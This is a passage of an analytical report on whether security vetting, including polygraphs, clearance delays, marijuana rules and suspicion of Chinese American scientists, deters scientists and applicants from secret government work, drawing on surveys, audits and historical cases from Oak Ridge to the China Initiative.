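Two-fifths of the young people in the ClearanceJobs survey had used marijuana in the previous year, and many did not know the rules that might disqualify them. According to Federal News Network's *Confusion over weed policies may be blunting new recruits for intelligence agencies*, only 23% knew that officials treat an applicant's marijuana use as one factor among several, and nearly a quarter thought that any past use was automatically disqualifying. After learning the actual policy, which forbids people with clearances from using marijuana at all, 25% said it would keep them from seeking a cleared job.

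One result suggests that some of these answers were careless. When asked whether the marijuana policy had ever led them to withdraw an application for a cleared job or decide not to apply, 71% of respondents said they had done neither, so 29% claimed to have done at least one. That share is surprisingly high, since most of the panel didn't know what the policy was and only 21% said that reporting drug or alcohol use would stop them from applying. Some respondents may have been expressing dislike of the policy rather than describing something they had done.

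Two studies of technical recruitment and vetting are often more useful for learning which rules disqualify candidates than what candidates object to. Michael Moskowitz and three colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory finished the first in December 2022. It appears as an appendix to the U.S. Department of Defense's 2024 report to Congress, *Mechanisms for Attracting and Retaining High Quality Talent*. The team interviewed human resources staff at the department, its laboratories and their own institution, and analysed job advertisements. They identified marijuana use, student debt and increasing contact with foreigners as things that could make it harder for technical experts to get clearances. This was an employer's view of who might fail vetting, and the team did not survey scientists about whether they would put up with it.

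The second comes from RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. In *Insights and Tools to Improve the Applicant Experience*, Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues (2026) concluded that vetting directly affects recruitment and retention, and that unclear guidance can discourage qualified applicants. They drew on four interviews with government vetting experts, three online sessions with security officers from industry, and RAND's earlier research. They didn't survey applicants or estimate how many had given up on applying.

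Walsh and colleagues summarise two earlier RAND studies that help explain why younger applicants might worry. In 2021, Marek Posard and colleagues found that younger generations were more likely to have student debt, cryptocurrency, past marijuana use and foreign-born friends or relatives, all of which can raise questions during vetting. In 2025, Ryan Andrew Brown and colleagues analysed applicants' social media posts and found that many applicants were confused about the requirements and how long the process would take. Some believed that student debt or foreign travel would automatically disqualify them.

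Misunderstanding may affect attitudes to the polygraph too. One government expert told Walsh's team there was a lot of misinformation about vetting, "particularly about polygraphs". If so, better information might reassure some applicants, as the Redmond panel suggested when it attributed scientists' scepticism partly to unfamiliarity. But accurate information would also include the National Research Council's findings on false positives, which could put others off.

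Applicants can also misjudge questions about their health. The defence company Leidos surveyed 300 prospective recruits for cleared jobs and interviewed 16 current and former clearance holders to learn whether applicants thought seeking mental health care would hurt their chances of getting a clearance. FEDagent's *Stigmas Still Exist Around Mental Health and Security Clearance Process* reports that Leidos found continuing stigma and misinformation, even though the government had changed its process to reduce the stigma. A person who avoids cleared work for this reason is reacting both to an intrusive question and to a mistaken idea of the rule behind it, and the two are hard to separate even in a well-designed survey.

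### Employers' estimates of losses to delay

In July 2012, ClearanceJobs surveyed 472 recruiters and hiring managers who had tried to fill a cleared post that year. When asked whether they had lost "highly qualified applicants" who dropped out because of the wait for a clearance, 48% said yes, 43% said no and 9% didn't know (*Hurry up and Wait*, 2012).

This question isolates delay well, but it does not measure how many candidates left. A recruiter would say yes after losing one applicant out of hundreds or half of them. Suppose each recruiter had dealt with 50 strong candidates. If each candidate had a 1.3% chance of withdrawing because of the wait, 48% of recruiters would have lost at least one. If each recruiter had dealt with only five, the chance would have to be about 12% to produce the same result.

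The figure was higher in a poll by the Northern Virginia Technology Council, a business association, where 64% of members said they had lost job candidates because of an inability to acquire a clearance. This result is harder to interpret. ClearanceJobs noted that it was unclear how many members had included candidates who could not wait, so the figure may combine people whom the government rejected with people who chose to give up.

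The waiting may be worse because applicants do not know how long it will last. ClearanceJobs reported that several people interviewed for a 2023 RAND study by David Stebbins and colleagues said the hardest part of vetting was the lack of transparency during the long wait. The RAND team thought this stress could lead candidates to accept other jobs. An employer could reduce these losses by telling applicants where they stood, even if the investigation took as long.

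Government auditors have surveyed employers more systematically. GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025) used a representative sample of 626 federal contractors. An estimated 45% of contractors said that getting an interim clearance now took less time, and 52% found it at least somewhat challenging to get information about investigations in progress. The margins of error were as high as 13 percentage points. Congress has told GAO to repeat the survey every two years until 2029, so GAO could cheaply add a question about how many candidates withdrew in the past year and what reasons they gave.

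Clearance delays shortened after 2019, according to official figures. Kuzminski and colleagues report that an initial Top Secret clearance took more than 400 days on average in 2019 and 170 days by late 2021. Those averages may not be reliable, since GAO found in December 2025 that more than 60% of the clearance data it reviewed from government agencies were unreliable. Even if the improvement was real, it followed a peak in 2019, so it does not show that recruiters lose fewer people to delay now than in 2012.

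### Objections to the employer

Some people would avoid secret work even if the government abolished vetting. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied this reluctance among AI professionals, whose skills the Defense Department wanted, in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020). The title combines one respondent's reason for working on a military project with another's reason against it.

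The researchers used LinkedIn to identify people with AI skills at American companies in six metropolitan areas. They emailed about 4,000 of them between March and May 2020, and 160 (4%) responded. They asked whether respondents generally felt "negative, neutral, or positive" about working on an AI project funded by a Defense Department grant or contract. Of the 140 who answered, 38% were positive, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter were negative.

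The most common reasons for not taking part were discomfort with how the Defense Department would use the technology and concern about causing harm. The survey also included an experiment that described a hypothetical military project and randomly varied its purpose and whether its scope was American or global. Respondents were more willing to work on humanitarian projects than on battlefield or back-office ones. Because the experiment did not vary vetting requirements, it could measure objections to the mission but not to vetting.

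CSET later compared this survey with another and concluded that in both, most technology professionals were comfortable with defence projects and willing to work on them. That is a generous reading of the first survey, in which only a minority felt positive about such work. An engineer who feels neutral about military work might accept an interesting project but decline it if it required a polygraph. For such engineers, the mission and the vetting can't be treated as separate causes of the decision, because strong attachment to the work makes vetting easier to tolerate.

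Distrust of the government as a whole may also matter. ClearanceJobs describes a survey by the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit group that promotes government careers, in which 37% of young Democrats and 30% of young Republicans trusted the federal government. Many of the young adults were not interested in working for it. If a survey asked such people about polygraphs, some who never intended to apply would probably say that the test would stop them from applying.

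### Why the answers can be too high or too low

All these results are stated preferences. A student can tell a pollster that a polygraph is unacceptable without turning down a salary or an interesting job. Survey questions that list off-putting requirements can inflate objections by drawing attention to each one, whereas a real job offer also includes colleagues, equipment, pay and a place to live. Respondents may also exaggerate on purpose, as Sandia's staff had reason to do.

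Other errors make the losses look too small. The CNAS survey mostly attracted people who were interested in government, and people who had already rejected it had little reason to respond. The CNAS interviewee who nearly went into the private sector because of the clearance process was a federal employee at the time. Someone with the same complaint who had left would have been much harder to find.

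Surveys can greatly understate how many people would refuse a polygraph if those people are less likely to respond. Suppose researchers send a survey about national security careers to 1,000 graduates who are qualified for secret work, 300 of whom would refuse a polygraph. If 10% of the refusers and 40% of the others respond, the researchers will hear from 30 refusers and 280 others. They would conclude that about 10% of graduates would refuse, when the true figure is 30%.

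To check for this kind of bias, the CSET team removed references to national defence and security from some invitations in a pilot, and the response rate did not noticeably change. This suggests that the topic did not keep people from responding, but Aiken and colleagues acknowledged that the 96% who did not respond might have had different attitudes to the Defense Department from those who did.

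People may also understate their objections out of embarrassment, because saying that a polygraph would stop you from applying can sound like an admission that you have something to hide. Respondents who have never seen a clearance form may underestimate how strongly they will feel about it. One security officer, who had counted 74 yes-or-no questions, told Walsh and colleagues that applicants complained about the number.

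These errors do not necessarily cancel out, because a survey can exaggerate departures while missing lost applicants. Surveys probably overstate how many employees will resign, because saying so is easier than resigning. Selection bias probably does the most to hide recruitment losses, because people who rule out secret work early rarely appear in surveys of applicants or staff.

### An experiment with job offers

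Researchers could separate the four complaints by showing people pairs of imaginary job offers and varying the terms at random. Each respondent might see eight pairs and choose one offer, or neither, from each. The offers could vary as follows:

| Feature | Versions to assign at random | Complaint it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vetting | References only; background investigation; investigation and counterintelligence-scope polygraph; investigation and full-scope polygraph | Intrusive questions |
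| Wait before starting | One month; six months; a year | Delay |
| Drug rule | No rule; no use after applying | Disqualifying rules |
| Work | Civilian research; nuclear weapons research | Dislike of the mission |
| Salary | Several amounts, from below the usual market rate to well above it | None; it gives the others a price |

A computer would assign the terms at random, so offers with and without a polygraph would on average have the same pay, wait and type of work. If people chose the polygraph offers less often, the polygraph would be the reason. The CNAS question could not support that conclusion because its government job always paid half as much as the private one.

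The salaries would show how much people mind the polygraph. Economists usually analyse such choices by giving each offer a score and assuming that the chance of choosing offer A over offer B is 1/(1 + e^−(A − B)), where A and B are the two scores. Suppose an extra $10,000 a year adds 0.2 to an offer's score and a polygraph subtracts 0.3. If two offers are otherwise identical, about 43% of people who accept one of them would choose the one with the polygraph. The employer would have to add $15,000 a year to that offer to make the two equally popular. A weapons laboratory could then compare the cost of higher salaries with the benefit of the test.

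Researchers could also test whether familiarity calms people down. Before respondents make their choices, researchers could give a random half of them a short, accurate account of the counterintelligence-scope polygraph, covering its topics, its likely error rate and what happens to people who fail. If those respondents mind the polygraph less than the others do, misinformation accounts for part of the resistance. If they mind it more, the Redmond panel was wrong to expect that experience would help.

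Researchers should invite everyone finishing a doctorate in physics, engineering or computer science at a range of universities, whether or not they are interested in government, and pay them to take part. Detecting a drop from 50% to 45% in the share who accept an offer takes about 1,600 answers for each of the two versions compared. If each person gives eight answers, that means at least 400 people, and more in practice because one person's answers tend to be alike. Comparing all four kinds of vetting would take at least twice as many. At CSET's response rate of 4%, recruiting even 400 people would require 10,000 invitations.

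The choices would still be hypothetical, but respondents would have to accept lower pay to avoid a polygraph. The researchers could check the answers by finding out where respondents worked a year or two later. Gehlhaus, Ryseff and Corrigan (2023), in *The Race for U.S. Technical Talent*, used data from LinkedIn profiles to trace how technical workers moved between the defence sector and other industries. With respondents' permission, the same kind of data could show whether those who rejected the polygraph in the survey later took jobs that required one.

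## Do scientists and applicants act on their objections?

There is less evidence of what people did about vetting than of what they said they would do, and most of it concerns applicants rather than serving scientists. Agencies have turned away thousands of applicants for failing a polygraph or breaking an eligibility rule. Only a handful of refusals are known, and no one seems to have counted the people who gave up waiting.

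### Polygraphs at Oak Ridge, 1946–1953

Some scientists at Oak Ridge took regular polygraph tests half a century before the protests at the weapons laboratories. The site's Y-12 plant enriched uranium for bombs, and the army officers in charge feared that workers would steal some of it. They considered examining people as they left work, but that involved strip searches, so they hired Leonarde Keeler, a polygraph examiner, instead. On 17 February 1946 he began testing the 690 employees of the building that handled the final product.

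Linehan (1990) reports in *The Oak Ridge Polygraph Program* that only five of the 690 objected. Four of them withdrew their objections when they learned that the examiners would not ask about their private lives. It is unclear what the fifth did. A laboratory superintendent later described another man who at first refused the test, but took it after some persuasion and admitted removing a small amount of natural uranium.

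Linehan belonged to the American Polygraph Association and thought highly of the programme, so he may have played down the resistance. Even so, only 0.7% of Keeler's group objected at all, far fewer than the share of Sandia's staff who said in 1999 that they would resign or transfer. The army was testing bomb plant staff six months after the end of a world war, and those staff had no scientific review that found the test unreliable. A similar promise about private life did not satisfy the Energy Department's scientists in 1999, because they had other objections.

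The plant could have lost far more people to failed examinations than to refusals. Keeler's examinations drew damaging admissions from 129 employees (18.7%), mostly about stolen tools and supplies. Nine of them confessed to stealing uranium, but according to Stephen Fienberg those confessions proved false. If the plant had dismissed everyone who made an admission, it would have lost nearly a fifth of the building's staff, but it is unclear how many people it dismissed.

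The Atomic Energy Commission later took over Oak Ridge and gave the testing to Russell Chatham, Keeler's former assistant. His firm's examiners tested up to 100 people a day at Y-12 and at K-25, another uranium plant. They retested final-product workers every three months and others once or twice a year. Fienberg's figure of well over 5,000 people under regular testing is plausible at that pace, since 100 tests a day come to about 25,000 a working year. The total number of people tested over seven years must have been higher, because staff came and went.

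Many of these people were not scientists. Chatham's examiners tested construction workers in two specially equipped trucks, as well as plant and office staff. In a June 1947 memorandum, *Continued and Extended Use of the Polygraph*, the site's head of operations, Sapirie, recommended the test only as a guard against theft. He did not want it merely to duplicate the FBI's inquiries into loyalty. Examiners later went beyond this and asked people whether they sympathised with communism.

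One engineer lost access to the site as a result. He had worked at Y-12 from 1943 to 1947, and in 1951 his new employer wanted to send him back as a visitor. On the test, he reacted strongly to questions about subversive movements and then named friends who had belonged to the Communist Party around 1939. After an FBI investigation, the commission barred him from Oak Ridge, though he kept limited access to secrets at his own firm in New York. Because he had agreed to take the test, a count of refusals would not include him.

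An independent survey in April 1951 asked roughly 60 employees what they thought of the programme. Only two resented it as an invasion of privacy, and Linehan reports that the scientists endorsed it without reservation. A senior physicist said he enjoyed passing each test, "to have a re-calibration so to speak." Another physicist, who ran a production department, knew of no resentment in his group.

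This is weak evidence that the scientists were content. Plant supervisors had chosen the participants, supposedly without regard to their opinions. The three questions were about whether the tests made people trust their colleagues, frightened wrongdoers or revealed disloyal intentions. None was about whether anyone had thought of leaving, and people who had already left could not take part. Even if the sample had been random, finding two resentful people out of 60 would be consistent with up to about 11% of the workforce being resentful.

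The commission's Washington office ended the programme in April 1953 because it provided "only a marginal increase of security", as Linehan quotes. That explanation doesn't mention staffing, but the commission also found that false positives had harmed morale and recruitment, a finding Senator Bingaman read to McSlarrow in 2003. It therefore seems to have counted the loss of staff among the programme's harms. The two reasons fit together, because a test that adds little security isn't worth even a modest loss of staff. The commission had overseen the tests for about six years and had little motive to exaggerate the harm, but without figures for resignations or rejected offers, its finding is only an informed opinion.

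### The lawsuit at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory

Scientists at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory fought a much milder kind of vetting for more than three years. NASA owns the laboratory and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) runs it, so the staff are contractor employees, like most scientists at the weapons laboratories. In 2004, President Bush ordered uniform identification standards for federal sites. The resulting rules required contractor employees with long-term access to complete a standard background check. The laboratory told its staff that anyone who did not complete the check would lose access and face dismissal by Caltech, according to Proskauer's *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), a law firm's summary of the case.

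In 2007, 28 JPL employees sued over a background check that did not include a polygraph. All held low-risk jobs and had never undergone a government background investigation. O'Keefe reports in *Supreme Court Upholds NASA/JPL's Background Checks* that they objected to questionnaires that would go to friends and casual acquaintances and could cover drug use, money troubles and sexual orientation. According to SpaceRef's *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Rules in Favor of JPL Employees*, which gives the plaintiffs' side, they also complained that Caltech required every employee to agree "voluntarily" to an investigation with no clear limits.

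Physics Today's *NASA privacy case reaches the Supreme Court* (2010) reports that the employees won nearly every round in the lower courts. When the court of appeals refused to reconsider one of those victories, Judge Kim McLane Wardlaw pointed out that the laboratory had operated since 1958 without background checks and was renowned for its scientific success (quoted in Guinnessy). This record shows that a laboratory doing mostly open research can thrive without such checks, but not that introducing them would drive anyone away.

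In January 2011 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for NASA. The scientists said they would wait to see what the agency did next, according to *NASA Scientists Lose Supreme Court Case on Background Checks* (2011). No one appears to have published how many of the 28 then completed the check, resigned or lost their jobs.

Without that number, the case is weak evidence of how many scientists would leave. The checks had been on hold since 2007, so for more than three years the plaintiffs could keep their jobs without undergoing them. Suing takes more time and nerve than signing a petition, so 28 plaintiffs are better evidence of strong feeling than 28 signatures. They were still fewer than 1% of a staff of several thousand, but others may have objected just as strongly without wanting to sue their employer. Caltech's personnel records for the year or two after the ruling could show whether the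 plaintiffs accepted the checks or left once they had to choose.

It is also unclear how many protesters at the weapons laboratories complied. So few people at Los Alamos had taken a polygraph test by late 2000 that most of the designers who signed the petition may never have been summoned, and so may have had no chance to comply or refuse. The only known compliance rate is from Oak Ridge, where four of five objectors complied, but five people are too few to generalise from.

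### The FBI's search for computer scientists

Applicants give up less by withdrawing than staff do by quitting, and the FBI has lost many applicants. In 2012 the bureau began a programme to strengthen its work against computer intrusions, and later gained authority to hire 134 computer scientists. In January 2015, 52 of those posts (39%) were still vacant, and five of the FBI's 56 field offices lacked the computer scientist they were supposed to have. These figures come from the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Implementation* (2015).

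A personnel official told the auditors that hiring was a "funneling process". A recruitment event might attract 5,000 interested people, of whom about 2,000 would meet the bureau's eligibility criteria and about two would get a job. The official was describing the hiring of agents and professional staff in general, not just computer scientists, and the round numbers are probably illustrative.

The first step in this funnel removes 3,000 people who may not have objected to vetting. FBI employees had to be US citizens and could not have used marijuana in the previous three years or any other illegal drug in the previous ten. Another official said the bureau lost a significant number of interested people because of these rules and the extensive background check. Some of them presumably learned of the rules and never applied, so they were both ineligible and deterred.

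The second step removes another 1,998 people, and the official did not say how many left for each reason. They would include people who lost interest, failed a test, took another job or were not the best candidates for the few vacancies. The polygraph alone can't explain a drop that large. According to GAO's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2024), which compares hiring at several agencies, 66% of applicants for FBI law enforcement posts passed the polygraph in fiscal 2018–2023. At that rate, 1,320 of the 2,000 eligible people would pass, or 660 for each of the two jobs.

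In a summary of the audit, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General blamed the recruiting difficulty on a background investigation more onerous than those of many private employers, and the retention difficulty on private-sector pay. But in the audit itself, FBI officials said that low pay also hurt recruitment, and that the 2013 budget cuts and a government-wide hiring freeze had slowed the hiring of computer scientists. A freeze leaves posts empty even when candidates are willing to fill them, so the 52 vacancies are not a count of scientists whom vetting drove away.

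The auditors interviewed more than 50 FBI officials, along with members of a joint task force and people from private companies. They could describe the obstacles they saw, but candidates who had turned the bureau down would have known better why they did. Most of the cyber agents interviewed said the FBI's mission kept them there despite higher-paying jobs elsewhere. These agents had all accepted the vetting, so we can't infer much from their loyalty about the people who had not.

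### Failed tests at the border agency

US Customs and Border Protection has much better data on polygraph failures, but its applicants wanted to be Border Patrol agents, customs officers, pilots or boat crew, not scientists. Most of them take a test that covers illegal drugs and serious crime as well as counterintelligence. A 2010 law requires every applicant for these posts to take a polygraph before starting work, though later rules let the agency exempt some.

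Only 25% of the applicants the border agency tested in fiscal 2015–2017 passed, and the annual pass rate has since ranged from 28% to 40%. Other employers fail a much smaller share of applicants. The Associated Press found an average failure rate of 28% across eight police agencies, while the head of the border agency put his agency's rate at about 65% (Los Angeles Times (2017)).

GAO's figures allow a comparison of the polygraph test with the rest of the hiring process. They cover fiscal 2018 through the first half of fiscal 2024 for the border agency, and through the end of fiscal 2023 for the other agencies.

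| Employer or post | Polygraph pass rate | Applicants who start work | Average time to hire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Border Patrol agents | 28–40% (whole agency) | 1.8% | 316 days |
| Customs officers | 28–40% (whole agency) | 2.5% | 578 days |
| Border agency's air and marine staff | 28–40% (whole agency) | 4.0% | 288 days |
| Secret Service | 36% | 1.7% | 247 days |
| FBI | 66% | 3.1% | 276 days |
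| Drug Enforcement Administration | 56% | 7.4% | 564 days |
| Immigration and Customs Enforcement | No polygraph | 3.6% | Not comparable |

Immigration and Customs Enforcement does not use a polygraph and hires less than 4% of its applicants. The Drug Enforcement Administration uses one and hires twice that share. Differences in pay, entry standards and the number of vacancies evidently matter a great deal, so the table cannot show how many more people an agency would hire if it dropped the test.

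A rough ceiling for the Border Patrol is easier to work out. Out of every 1,000 applicants, 18 start work. About a third of those tested pass the polygraph, so if everyone passed and did equally well in the other steps, the number would triple to 54. But at least 39% of the people who failed had admitted something that disqualified them, such as illegal drug use or another crime. If the agency still rejected them, about 40 of the 1,000 would start work. The polygraph may therefore screen out more than half of the people who would otherwise start work, but without it the agency would still lose about 960 of every 1,000 applicants at other stages.

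Some of the people who fail are innocent, though no one knows how many. About 23,000 applicants passed in fiscal 2018–2023, which implies that roughly 46,000 did not. At least 18,000 of them made a disqualifying admission, so up to 28,000 may have failed on their charts alone. The last figure is probably too high, because the agency records admissions only when an examiner calls an adjudicator during the test. Union officials told GAO about applicants who failed this agency's polygraph but passed another agency's, or who already held security clearances.

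Anfinsen, discussing the Border Patrol's recruitment crisis with Fox News, said he believed the polygraph was losing the agency "a lot of really great people". He said rejected applicants often join other forces, such as the Texas Department of Public Safety. Those applicants stay in law enforcement, whereas a nuclear weapons physicist would have few other places to do similar work.

The agency's unfilled posts are poor evidence against the polygraph, because customs officers and Border Patrol agents mostly take the same test. The agency met its staffing targets for customs officers in fiscal 2020–2023 but began missing them for Border Patrol agents in 2021. Along the northern border, the number of agents at work fell by about 6% between fiscal 2019 and 2024 even though authorised posts increased, according to HSToday's *GAO* (2026). Many Border Patrol stations are in remote places with few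 schools or doctors. The reasons departing law enforcement staff gave most often were location, poor communication from senior leaders and lack of time for life outside work.

The agency also lost candidates because of its eligibility rules. Officials thought they might be losing thousands a year over recent marijuana use, including people who never applied. In May 2023 the agency reduced the time applicants had to have gone without marijuana from two years to 90 days. A year later it stopped automatically disqualifying people who had used it within those 90 days. Unlike people who object to polygraphs on principle, many of these candidates needed only a change in the rules.

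Scientists would probably fail much less often than these applicants. The Energy Department reported no failures in its early tests, which did not cover drugs or ordinary crime and were given to people who had already passed a background investigation. In April 2023 the border agency began giving a counterintelligence-only test to applicants for higher-grade posts, most of them in its air and marine branch. Their pass rate would better indicate how scientists might do, but GAO's figures combine the two tests.

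### How much the wait costs

The polygraph accounts for only a small part of the time needed to hire someone. At the border agency, the polygraph step took 53 days in fiscal 2018 and 19 days in fiscal 2023, while Border Patrol agents waited an average of 316 days between applying and starting work. Applicants complete some other steps at the same time, so dropping the polygraph might save less than 19 days.

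Suppose that 3% of waiting applicants take another job each month. About 27% would then leave during a 316-day wait. Shortening the wait by 19 days would reduce the loss to 26%, while shortening it to six months would reduce it to 17%. An employer worried about impatient applicants would therefore gain more by first looking for time to cut in the rest of the process.

GAO did not compare hiring times with those at Immigration and Customs Enforcement, partly because that agency has no polygraph and measures time differently. Among agencies that use the polygraph, a longer wait does not always come with fewer hires. The Drug Enforcement Administration takes twice as long to hire as the FBI but hires more than twice the share of its applicants. The average wait for customs officers exceeded 800 days in fiscal 2022 because their agency had accepted far more qualified applicants than it had vacancies,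 but it still met its staffing target that year.

These agencies had so many applicants that they could lose some and still fill their jobs. But a weapons laboratory looking for a specialist in nuclear simulation may have only a few candidates, and the best of them are likely to have other offers. Douglas Post lost one of his best people at Livermore after a 13-month wait for a clearance, because of the delay rather than the polygraph. This is one of the few documented cases of a weapons laboratory losing someone to vetting.

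Officials have sometimes used the polygraph to let people start work sooner. The forerunner of the National Security Agency began "voluntary" testing of civilian applicants in 1951, when it had thousands of clearances to process. The NSA made the test compulsory in December 1953, eight months after the Atomic Energy Commission had abandoned its own programme (*On the Origins of the NSA Polygraph Program*). At Oak Ridge, Chatham's trucks helped contractors get emergency clearances for construction workers. The Energy Department similarly offered interim clearances to people who volunteered for the test, but most of the scientists who protested already had clearances and so had nothing to gain from the offer.

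### Wider polygraph use in 2025 and 2026

US agencies have used polygraphs much more often since 2025, mainly to find out who has been talking to reporters. FBI director Kash Patel announced such tests in April 2025, and other agency heads made similar efforts, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. By July the FBI had reportedly questioned dozens of its staff and asked one senior employee whether they had said anything negative about Patel (Marcus, in *The FBI is using lie detectors to test employee loyalty*). Patel told the Senate in May 2026 that he had not ordered polygraph tests, but several people familiar with recent tests told the New York Times that he had.

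In 2026, as part of the Pentagon's search for leakers, investigators gave polygraph tests to about 50 members of the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officers (Loving (2026), *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests*). CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* (2026) reported that some of the highest-ranking military officials also had to take a test.

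No one appears to have published a count of people who resigned or withdrew applications because of these tests. *FBI Under Patel Uses Polygraphs to Root Out Critics* (Neavling) mentions "departures" in its headline, but the story describes senior officials whom the bureau forced out or reassigned, not people who left because they objected to the polygraph. Most of these tests also concerned particular leaks, so they were closer to specific-incident polygraphs than to screening. Few if any of the people known to have taken them were scientists.

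FBI staff had another reason for resentment. Patel exempted his deputy, Dan Bongino, and two other new senior officials from passing the polygraph normally required for access to the most sensitive secrets, according to Defense One's *FBI Director Kash Patel waived polygraph tests for deputy, senior staff* (2025). The physicist who ran a production department at Oak Ridge had accepted his own tests as routine, but thought the programme was weaker unless everyone with equal access had to take them.

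Researchers could look for an effect in the FBI's turnover, which averaged 5.6% a year among law enforcement staff in fiscal 2018–2023. They would have to separate resignations from removals and compare the offices where testing increased with those where it did not.

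## Are foreign-born and Chinese American scientists affected more?

Vetting may deter some scientists much more than others. A person who expects investigators to distrust their name or birthplace has more to fear from the same questions. Chinese American scientists at the weapons laboratories also had the example of Wen Ho Lee, whose favourable polygraph result the FBI had overturned. If these scientists account for most of the losses, overall turnover could change little even while a laboratory lost many of its best candidates in fields that recruit heavily from abroad.

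### Suspicion at the laboratories

In the summer of 1999, a few months after Los Alamos fired Lee, Richardson set up a task force on racial profiling. Its 19 members included Edward Curran and the directors of the three weapons laboratories, and its delegations visited eight Energy Department sites. The Task Force Against Racial Profiling's *Final Report* (2000) describes widespread distrust. Asian American employees said that managers and colleagues questioned their loyalty, and they thought counterintelligence staff were targeting people of Chinese descent. Employees at several sites recalled security briefings that repeatedly accused Chinese students and other Chinese nationals of stealing secrets. Curran later told his staff to avoid even the appearance of singling out one group.

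Managers and employees feared a "brain drain", but the task force admitted that "clear evidence is not available". In June 1999, six months before prosecutors indicted Lee, Livermore's director had said that none of the lab's 7,000 employees had quit over the suspicions, according to the Los Angeles Times (1999).

GAO's *DOE Weapons Laboratories* (2002) has the best figures on departures. GAO compared the managers and professionals who left the three laboratories in fiscal 1998–2000, allowing for age, length of service, education, type of job, citizenship and clearance level. It found no significant difference in departures between Asian staff and white men at any of the laboratories. This is good evidence against a mass departure. But GAO combined the three years, and the public had not heard of Lee for roughly the first half of them, so a modest rise afterwards would be hard to see. GAO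 also lacked the data to compare the groups' chances of being hired, and even that comparison would have left out people who had stopped applying.

Official inquiries found little proof of bias in the vetting itself. A Justice Department report called the FBI's investigation of Lee "deeply and fundamentally flawed" but rejected his claim that investigators had singled him out by race. In October 2000, Richardson announced five steps against profiling, including an inquiry by the Energy Department's inspector general (Department of Energy, *Energy Secretary Takes Additional Actions to Fight Discrimination*, 2000). The resulting report, *Special Review of Profiling Concerns at the Department of Energy* (Friedman, 2001), found only four possible cases of unfair treatment by national origin in clearance renewals and responses to security violations, and concluded that none supported the complaint.

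Friedman could easily have missed other cases. The department kept no central record of national origin. Its ombudsman spoke of "strong and continuing allegations about bias and profiling" but would not identify the people who had confided in him. Friedman also cited a 1994 GAO report on three of the department's offices, which found that officials had suspended the clearances of some racial or ethnic groups more often than chance would predict. The department disputed GAO's method.

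Scientists' beliefs mattered as much for recruitment as the inquiries' findings. Steven Aftergood had argued that unfounded worries about the polygraph could still cause the laboratories to lose staff, and the same is true of worries about bias.

### The boycott of 2000

In March 2000 Asian Pacific Americans in Higher Education, an academic group, urged Asian American scientists not to apply for jobs at the national laboratories. The Association for Asian American Studies joined the call in late May (Democracy Now!, *Downloading While Asian*). Ling-chi Wang, a professor of ethnic studies at Berkeley, led the boycott. He complained of racial profiling, unequal pay, and discrimination in recruitment, promotion and the allocation of coveted research projects (Scharfenberg 2002, *UC professor again urges Asian Americans to abstain from working at Lawrence*). Scientists who joined the boycott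 may therefore have objected to much more than vetting.

Los Alamos probably did lose some recruits to the boycott. CBS News' *Wen Ho Lee Backlash At Weapons Labs* reports that Richard Mah, an associate director there, said the boycott had greatly affected the laboratory's ability to hire Asian Americans. The laboratories were negotiating with Wang at the time, so Mah had little reason to exaggerate Wang's influence. Salon's *Secret costs* (2000) mentions a New York Times article from that July, which found that fewer Asian and Asian American scientists were applying to Los Alamos and accepting jobs there.

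Firm numbers are harder to find. *Why Science Can't Be Done in Isolation*, an essay from the period, reports a 60% drop in top researchers accepting postdoctoral fellowships at Los Alamos. But that figure covers researchers of every background, and a fall from ten people to four would produce it. At Livermore, the Asian American share of the staff rose slightly between 1995 and 2000, but almost all of that period came before the boycott.

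By March 2002 the three weapons laboratories were offering to change their hiring and promotion practices if the boycott ended. That month, hundreds of Asian American employees at Livermore also became part of a class-action lawsuit alleging discrimination. Wang said he would help the laboratories recruit once the two sides had an agreement. In June he was still waiting for approval from the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the laboratories for the Energy Department. It is unclear whether or when he formally called off the boycott.

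### The moratorium on foreign nationals

Lee and many of the scientists Wang hoped to persuade were American citizens. Foreign nationals faced a more direct obstacle. From November 1999, Los Alamos had a moratorium on hiring them, although Richardson was willing to consider waivers. Allen Hartford, the laboratory's director of science and technology programmes, told Daukantas that the moratorium had barely affected the quarterly intake of postdoctoral fellows. Three of the 56 applicants that December were foreign nationals.

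Hartford's figure can't show that the moratorium did little harm. It covers a single quarter, and some or all of the applicants may have applied after the moratorium began. Foreign scientists who knew that the laboratory was not hiring them had little reason to apply, so the low number could be an effect of the moratorium. Some physical science departments drew half of their graduate students from abroad. If a quarter of the laboratory's usual applicants were foreign, about 14 of the 56 would normally have been foreign. The number of foreign applicants in earlier Decembers would show whether three was unusual.

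Losing young scientists could also harm the laboratory later. In their *Report on Foreign National Involvement at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (1999), the laboratory's Fellows, a group of its senior scientists, called universities its "life-blood" because universities supplied students, postdoctoral fellows and future staff.

Joe Thompson, a Los Alamos physicist whose research was unclassified, had to withdraw a job offer to a top postdoctoral candidate he had spent almost a year recruiting. One of his foreign scientists had also left because he no longer felt comfortable at the lab (Christian Science Monitor's *After spy charges, foreigners feel unwelcome at labs*). Only the departure shows how a scientist responded to suspicion, because the candidate may still have been willing to come.

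### Fear during the China Initiative

Much more evidence comes from the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from 2018 to 2022 and focused on the theft of technology and intellectual property. Fortune (2024) cites MIT Technology Review figures showing that nearly 90% of the people charged were of Chinese heritage and only a quarter of the charges led to convictions. In 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, also began asking universities about scientists who had not disclosed foreign support.

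Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the crossfire*, surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities. They found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 61% had considered leaving the United States and 45% were avoiding federal grant applications. These shares are probably too high, because the survey used a convenience sample of scientists the researchers could reach, and the researchers acknowledged that frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer. Although 61% had considered leaving, most respondents intended to stay.

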